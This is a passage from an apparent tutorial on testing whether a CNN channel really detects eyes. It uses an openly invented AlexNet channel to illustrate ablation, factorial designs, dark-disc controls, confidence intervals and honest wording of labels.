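| Very weak | Eye channels are the foundation of how the network works. | No particular result would contradict it. |
| Weak | If eyes matter to the network, it should have eye channels. | An eye channel can exist without being used. |
| Average | If the network needs eye channels, removing them should lower its accuracy. | It doesn't specify which pictures should be affected. |
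| Strong | Removing an eye channel should lower accuracy on pictures with visible eyes, and more so for more selective channels. If the network relies more on a mixture of channels, removing that direction should do more damage. | It requires a good estimate of the direction. |

Bau and colleagues' experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches is a good example to follow. They chose the 20 channels that best matched trees and predicted that removing those channels would remove trees from the pictures. The area showing trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. The result would have counted against the labels if the trees had remained or the buildings had disappeared too.

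The strong claim can still fail for a channel that the network uses. If three channels carry the same information about eyes, removing one may have little effect, so the experimenter should also remove all three together. As a control, they can remove three other channels with similar average activations, since removing any three active channels may do some damage.

Removing a direction has another side effect. For a direction v of length 1, the experimenter replaces the activations x with

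x − (v · x)v.

Suppose researchers remove the flower direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), from the layer with two channels. An eye produces activations of 10 and 0, so v · x is 6, and subtracting 6v leaves 6.4 and −4.8. The first channel's activation has fallen by more than a third although there was no flower in the picture, and the second channel's is now negative, which never happens after a ReLU. The later layers were not trained on such values. Removing random directions gives some idea of how much damage these unfamiliar values cause. Removing a suspected eye direction should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones does, and mainly in pictures where eyes are visible.

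## A worked test of a suspected eye channel

An appendix to *Feature Visualization* labels one channel in InceptionV1's layer 4a "Dog eyes". Suppose an experimenter finds a similar channel in AlexNet's conv5, and the nine photographs that activate it most all show eyes. This channel and its scores are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real one.

### Predictions before measurements

The experimenter first lists the possible explanations and what each predicts for pictures the channel hasn't processed yet. The channel score is the maximum of the activation map after the ReLU. A score counts as high if it is at least 60% of the average for unedited faces, low if it is at most 35%, and middling if in between.

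| What drives the channel | Face with eyes painted out | Eyes alone on grey | Dark disc in light ring | Light disc in dark ring | Button or wheel hub | Face with eyes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, open or closed | low | high | low | low | low | high |
| Open eye only | low | high | low | low | low | low |
| Lashes and brows | low | high | low | low | low | high |
| Whole face | middling | low | low | low | low | high |
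| Skin | high | low | low | low | low | high |
| Dark disc in light surround | low | high | high | middling | high | low |
| Any circular outline | low | high | high | high | high | low |

The predictions depend on how the experimenter makes the pictures. In this test, the experimenter paints out the eyes by covering the eyes, lashes and brows with skin copied from the cheek, so a skin channel should still respond. The pictures of eyes on grey include the lashes and brows.

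The rows for "eye, open or closed" and "lashes and brows" are identical, so these pictures can't distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter therefore adds a photograph of a hairline against a bare forehead, which should excite a channel for lashes and brows but not one for eyes. This problem is easy to fix before the measurements, but afterwards the experimenter would be tempted to overlook it and choose the more interesting name.

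Leavitt and Morcos warn that choices such as whether to collect more data, exclude observations or combine conditions can produce misleading conclusions. So the experimenter also decides in advance how many photographs to use, when to discard a failed edit and how large the discs should be.

### The two-by-two design

The experimenter takes 50 photographs, each showing one person with both eyes visible, that were not used to name the channel. They paint out the eyes in a copy of each photograph, then paste the original eyes onto a plain grey picture in the same positions. The fourth input is a plain grey picture without eyes. The table gives the average scores and the differences between them.

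| | With eyes | Without eyes | Effect of eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Grey background | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Effect of the rest of the face | 2.0 | 2.0 | |

The top row tests necessity. Removing the eyes lowers the score by 5.5, or 69%, so the channel's usual response to a face depends heavily on something in the eye region. The row below tests sufficiency. The eyes raise the score by 5.5 even with no face around them, so the channel can respond strongly without a whole face.

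The rest of the face raises the score by 2.0, with or without the eyes. The nostrils, the corners of the mouth or the skin could cause this increase. The eyes have a larger effect, but the channel also responds to something else in the face.

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of eyes:

(8.0 − 2.5) − (6.0 − 0.5) = 0.

An interaction of zero means that, on average, eyes add the same amount with or without the rest of the face. A channel for whole faces would give a positive interaction. For example, if eyes alone scored only 1.0 and the other three scores stayed the same, the effect of eyes without a face would be 0.5 and the interaction would be 5.0. The design is therefore just as useful for testing a face channel such as conv5_151. A negative interaction would suggest that eyes and some other part of the face can substitute for each other.

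If a single photograph has these four scores, the eyes and the rest of the face must both contribute to the channel's response at the same position, because the score is the maximum over all positions. If the rest of the face excited the channel only at positions away from the eyes, the complete face would score 6.0, the larger of the two separate responses, instead of 8.0.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* used a similar design with real neurons, combining the eyes and mouths of different monkeys. For one neuron, the choice of eyes explained 38% of the variance in its responses, the choice of mouth 2% and the interaction 2%. For the imaginary channel, the eyes account for 88% of the variance among the four averages and the rest of the face for 12%. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because the monkey study exchanged eyes instead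 of removing them and its total variance includes variation that neither part explains.

An average interaction of zero can hide large interactions in individual photographs. If the interaction were 3.0 in half of the photographs and −3.0 in the other half, the average would be zero, but the eyes' effect on the channel would depend on the face in the first half, and the eyes would substitute for the face in the second. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interaction for each photograph before averaging.

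### The dark-disc control

So far the results support the eye label. But all the pictures with eyes also contain dark discs in light surrounds, so the experimenter draws such a disc for each photograph, matching its size and contrast to the person's iris and the white around it. On grey, the discs score 5.6 on average, which is 5.1 above the plain grey picture. Eyes alone score 5.5 above it. The discs therefore reproduce

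(5.6 − 0.5) / (6.0 − 0.5) = 5.1 / 5.5 ≈ 93%

of the effect of eyes alone. The lids, lashes, brows and corners of the eyes, which the discs lack, account for at most a small part of that effect.

The comparison would be unfair if the discs had more contrast than the eyes. Trying 20 disc sizes and reporting only the best would also be unfair unless the experimenter did the same with the eyes.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a control for this problem in a study of monkey visual neurons. The researchers generate pictures from a verbal description of what a neuron responds to, then slightly shift, rotate and resize them. They do the same to random natural images, so the extra versions alone can't explain a stronger response to the generated pictures.

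A disc and an eye could also produce similar scores for different reasons. To check this, the experimenter puts the discs where the eyes had been in the painted-out faces. The average score rises from 2.5 to 7.5, close to the 7.6 we would expect from adding 5.1. The experimenter also colours the irises and pupils white in the images of eyes on grey, leaving the lids, lashes and brows unchanged, and the score falls from 6.0 to 1.3. So the dark disc is enough to produce most of the response, and the eyes lose most of their effect without it.

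A similar control changed the interpretation of real face cells. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared photographs of objects that look like faces with photographs of the same kinds of object that don't. The researchers divided the pictures into quarters and showed each quarter alone. The quarters containing the object parts that looked like eyes preserved 75% of the cells' selectivity in the central part of the inferior temporal cortex and 78% in the anterior part. The corresponding figure was only 15.5% for people's ratings of how face-like the pictures were. What looks like an eye to a person can therefore be a poor guide to what excites a cell, and the same may be true of a channel.

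### Buttons, wheels, reversed contrast and closed eyes

A disc drawn on a grey background is an unusual picture, so the experimenter also tests photographs of objects that contain dark discs. The experimenter uses the remaining pictures to test the other explanations.

| Picture | Average score | Share of the score for a face |
|---|---|---|
| Dark button on pale cloth | 5.2 | 65% |
| Wheel with a dark hub in a pale centre | 4.9 | 61% |
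| Light disc in a dark ring | 3.4 | 43% |
| Face with eyes closed | 2.7 | 34% |
| Hairline against a bare forehead | 0.9 | 11% |

Buttons and wheels score high, so the response to discs isn't limited to drawings. The wheel only just meets the 60% threshold, but the button and the drawn disc exceed it by more, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the wheel. If wheels had scored low, the experimenter would have needed to test the hubs without spokes, in case the spokes suppressed the channel's response.

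When we reverse the contrast, the channel responds moderately. We would expect this if the channel detects dark discs, and it is evidence against the channel detecting circular outlines.

Faces with closed eyes score only 0.2 more than faces with the eyes painted out, so the lids and lashes contribute very little. This is evidence against a channel for eyes in general or for lashes and brows. The channel's responses to discs, buttons and wheels are evidence against a channel for open eyes only. Of the seven rows in the prediction table, only the one for a dark disc in a light surround matches all the results.

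*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* suggests a more thorough test of contrast. The researchers drew cartoon faces with 11 parts and gave each part a random brightness. For each of the 55 pairs of parts, they tested whether a unit's response depended on which part was lighter. An experimenter could do the same with a drawn eye made of an iris, a white, a lid, a brow and the surrounding skin, which gives ten pairs. A dark-disc channel should respond mainly to the iris being darker than the white. If the channel being tested also responded more when the brow was darker than the skin, that would be some evidence that it detects a more eye-like feature.

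Different results could restore the eye label. The clearest case would require the disc to score less than a quarter of the effect of eyes (below about 1.9), and buttons and wheels to score low too. Eyes with white irises would also have to keep most of their effect, or a complete drawing of an eye would have to score well above the same strokes rearranged. A high score for closed eyes would support a broader label that included them, if the hairline scored low.

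If the discs instead had an intermediate score of 3.3, they would reproduce 51% of the effect of eyes. "Responds to dark discs, and more strongly to eyes" would then describe the channel better than either short label.

### Uncertainty over images

The average fall of 5.5 comes from 50 photographs, and another 50 would give a slightly different average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the falls vary between photographs, is 3.0. A 95% confidence interval for the average fall is

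5.5 ± 1.96 × 3.0/√50 ≈ 5.5 ± 0.8,

or about 4.7 to 6.3. If we repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average for that kind of photograph.

The interval is for the average fall and doesn't predict the change in a single photograph. For example, 35 falls of 7.4 and 15 of 1.0 would produce almost the same average and standard deviation. In that case, the experimenter should look at the 15 exceptions, which might be profiles, very small faces or pictures with a dark button on a collar. In one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' tests, removing the labelled object from six pictures raised a unit's activation in one of them, which an average alone would not reveal.

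The calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 50 photographs show only ten people, five times each, the sample is effectively smaller, because edits to the same person's eyes will probably have similar effects. With ten independent falls and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 3.4 to 7.6. If the experimenter makes ten versions of each edit, they should average the falls from the ten versions for each photograph and still use a sample size of 50, not 500.

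The comparison between eyes and discs needs its own interval. Because each disc matches one person's eyes, the experimenter can subtract the disc's score from the eyes' score for each photograph. The average difference is 0.4. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, the interval is about −0.1 to 0.9. The discs may therefore work as well as the eyes, or the eyes may have a small advantage. Even if that advantage were 0.9, the discs would reproduce 84% of the effect of eyes, so the uncertainty doesn't justify labelling the channel an eye detector.

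With a standard deviation of 2.0 between photographs, the interval for the interaction would be about −0.6 to 0.6. There could therefore be an average interaction, but it would probably be small.

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* also compared the responses to covered faces with those to non-face regions of the same pictures, using 12 pictures for one monkey and 10 for the other. This removes differences between pictures that affect both regions equally, but 10 or 12 pictures can't represent all the situations in which something covers a face.

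### Why fresh photographs matter

Testing the channel on the nine photographs used to name it would exaggerate the effect of eyes. A photograph can reach the top nine because of its eyes, but also because its lighting or background happens to activate the channel. Suppose the top nine average 14.0, compared with 8.0 for new photographs of faces. Nearly any substantial edit could disrupt a chance feature that raised those scores, so a fall from 14.0 would be weak evidence of how eyes affect the channel in ordinary pictures.

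The experimenter shouldn't choose new photographs for their high scores either. It's better to include every photograph that meets a rule set in advance, such as showing one person with both eyes visible, and to report how many leave the channel at zero. Excluding those without saying so would make the channel seem more dependable than it is. If the experimenter adjusted the discs while looking at the channel's responses, the experimenter needs new photographs to test the discs too.

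Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give a real example of a label that failed on new images. They derived two labels for neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 from pictures that strongly activated it, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then generated new pictures for each label and measured how reliably these activated the neuron. The rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coats, so the beard label was probably wrong, which the original pictures had not shown.

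However, a high rate on generated pictures wouldn't be enough to show that the imaginary channel detects eyes, because a dark-disc channel would also respond to nearly every picture of an open eye. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a test for this kind of error. The test starts with a label that exactly matches a neuron's activations and removes half of the inputs the label covers. The neuron still responds to everything under the narrower label, but the label now misses half of what activates the neuron. A good evaluation method should give the narrower label a lower score. A method that measures only how often inputs under the label activate the neuron would fail this test, because the rate is 1 for both labels.

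The researchers also test the opposite error, an overly broad label, by adding random inputs until the label covers twice as many as it should. For the imaginary channel, "dark shape" could be such a label, because it covers discs but also hairlines and shadows, to which the channel may barely respond.

### Edits elsewhere and other channels

To find out how much of the 5.5 comes from the painting, the experimenter paints over two areas of cheek with skin from elsewhere on the face. Each area is as large as an eye and about as far from the centre of the receptive field. The average score falls from 8.0 to 7.7, and subtracting this 0.3 from the 5.5 leaves 5.2 for the eyes. If painting the cheeks had lowered the score by 4.0, only 1.5 would have remained, and most of the apparent effect of the eyes would have come from the edit.

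The control has to go through exactly the same steps as the main edit. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their image-editing model sometimes returned a picture at a different resolution, which could lower activations by itself. An experimenter who edited the eyes with such a model but copied the cheeks by hand would miss this problem. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, the researchers matched their pictures by placing a grey cross over both the rearranged and the intact ones, because rearranging a picture's quarters creates new edges where they meet.

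Applying the same tests to other channels shows whether this one is unusual. This requires no extra runs, because the network calculates all 256 conv5 channels for every picture. Some channels have much larger activations than others, so to make the effects comparable, the experimenter divides each one by the standard deviation of that channel's scores across ordinary photographs. If the suspected channel's standard deviation is 1.1, its effect of 5.5 equals 5 standard deviations. Another channel with an effect of only 3.0 but a standard deviation of 0.5 responds more strongly on this scale, at 6 standard deviations.

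Suppose the experimenter finds that eyes raise 14 other channels by at least 3 standard deviations, and that in three of these, discs produce less than a quarter of the increase that eyes do. Those three are better candidates for the eye label than the channel that prompted the test. But the experimenter picked them out of 256 channels, so he or she needs to test them on another set of photographs before anyone labels them.

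If most other channels in the layer respond to eyes as strongly as the suspected one, the results may still be correct, but calling it "the" eye channel would be misleading. If hardly any do, the channel is unusual in its layer. Neither result would show that the network uses the channel to classify pictures. Showing that requires ablating the channel.

### Wording the verdict

Even in a careful study, a label can claim more than the results support. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 neurons and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new pictures of the concept activated the neuron. It confirmed 32 labels, and for 29 of these, pictures of the concept also produced significantly stronger responses than other pictures. But the neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of snowy mountain pictures and about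 53% of the others. It would be fair to describe this neuron as more often active for snowy mountains, but not as a "snowy mountain detector", because that would suggest other pictures rarely activate it.

For the imaginary channel, "dark disc in a light surround, including eyes" is a much better short label than "eye detector". A full report should also give the network, the layer, the channel score and the kinds of pictures tested. How often a response outside the test indicates an eye depends on how common eyes and other dark discs are.

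| Wording that overstates the results | Wording that the results justify |
|---|---|
| The channel detects eyes. | The channel responds strongly to dark discs in light surrounds, including eyes, buttons and wheel hubs. |
| The channel needs eyes to respond. | Painting out the eyes in 50 new photographs of faces lowered the score by 5.5 on average, with a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 6.3. Painting equal areas of cheek lowered it by 0.3. |
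| The channel recognizes an eye even without a face. | Eyes alone raised the score by 5.5, and matched dark discs reproduced about 93% of this effect. |
| The channel ignores the rest of the face. | The rest of the face added about 2.0 on average, whether or not the eyes were visible. |
| The channel is the network's eye detector. | Several other channels in the layer also respond to eyes, and these tests don't show whether the network uses this one. |
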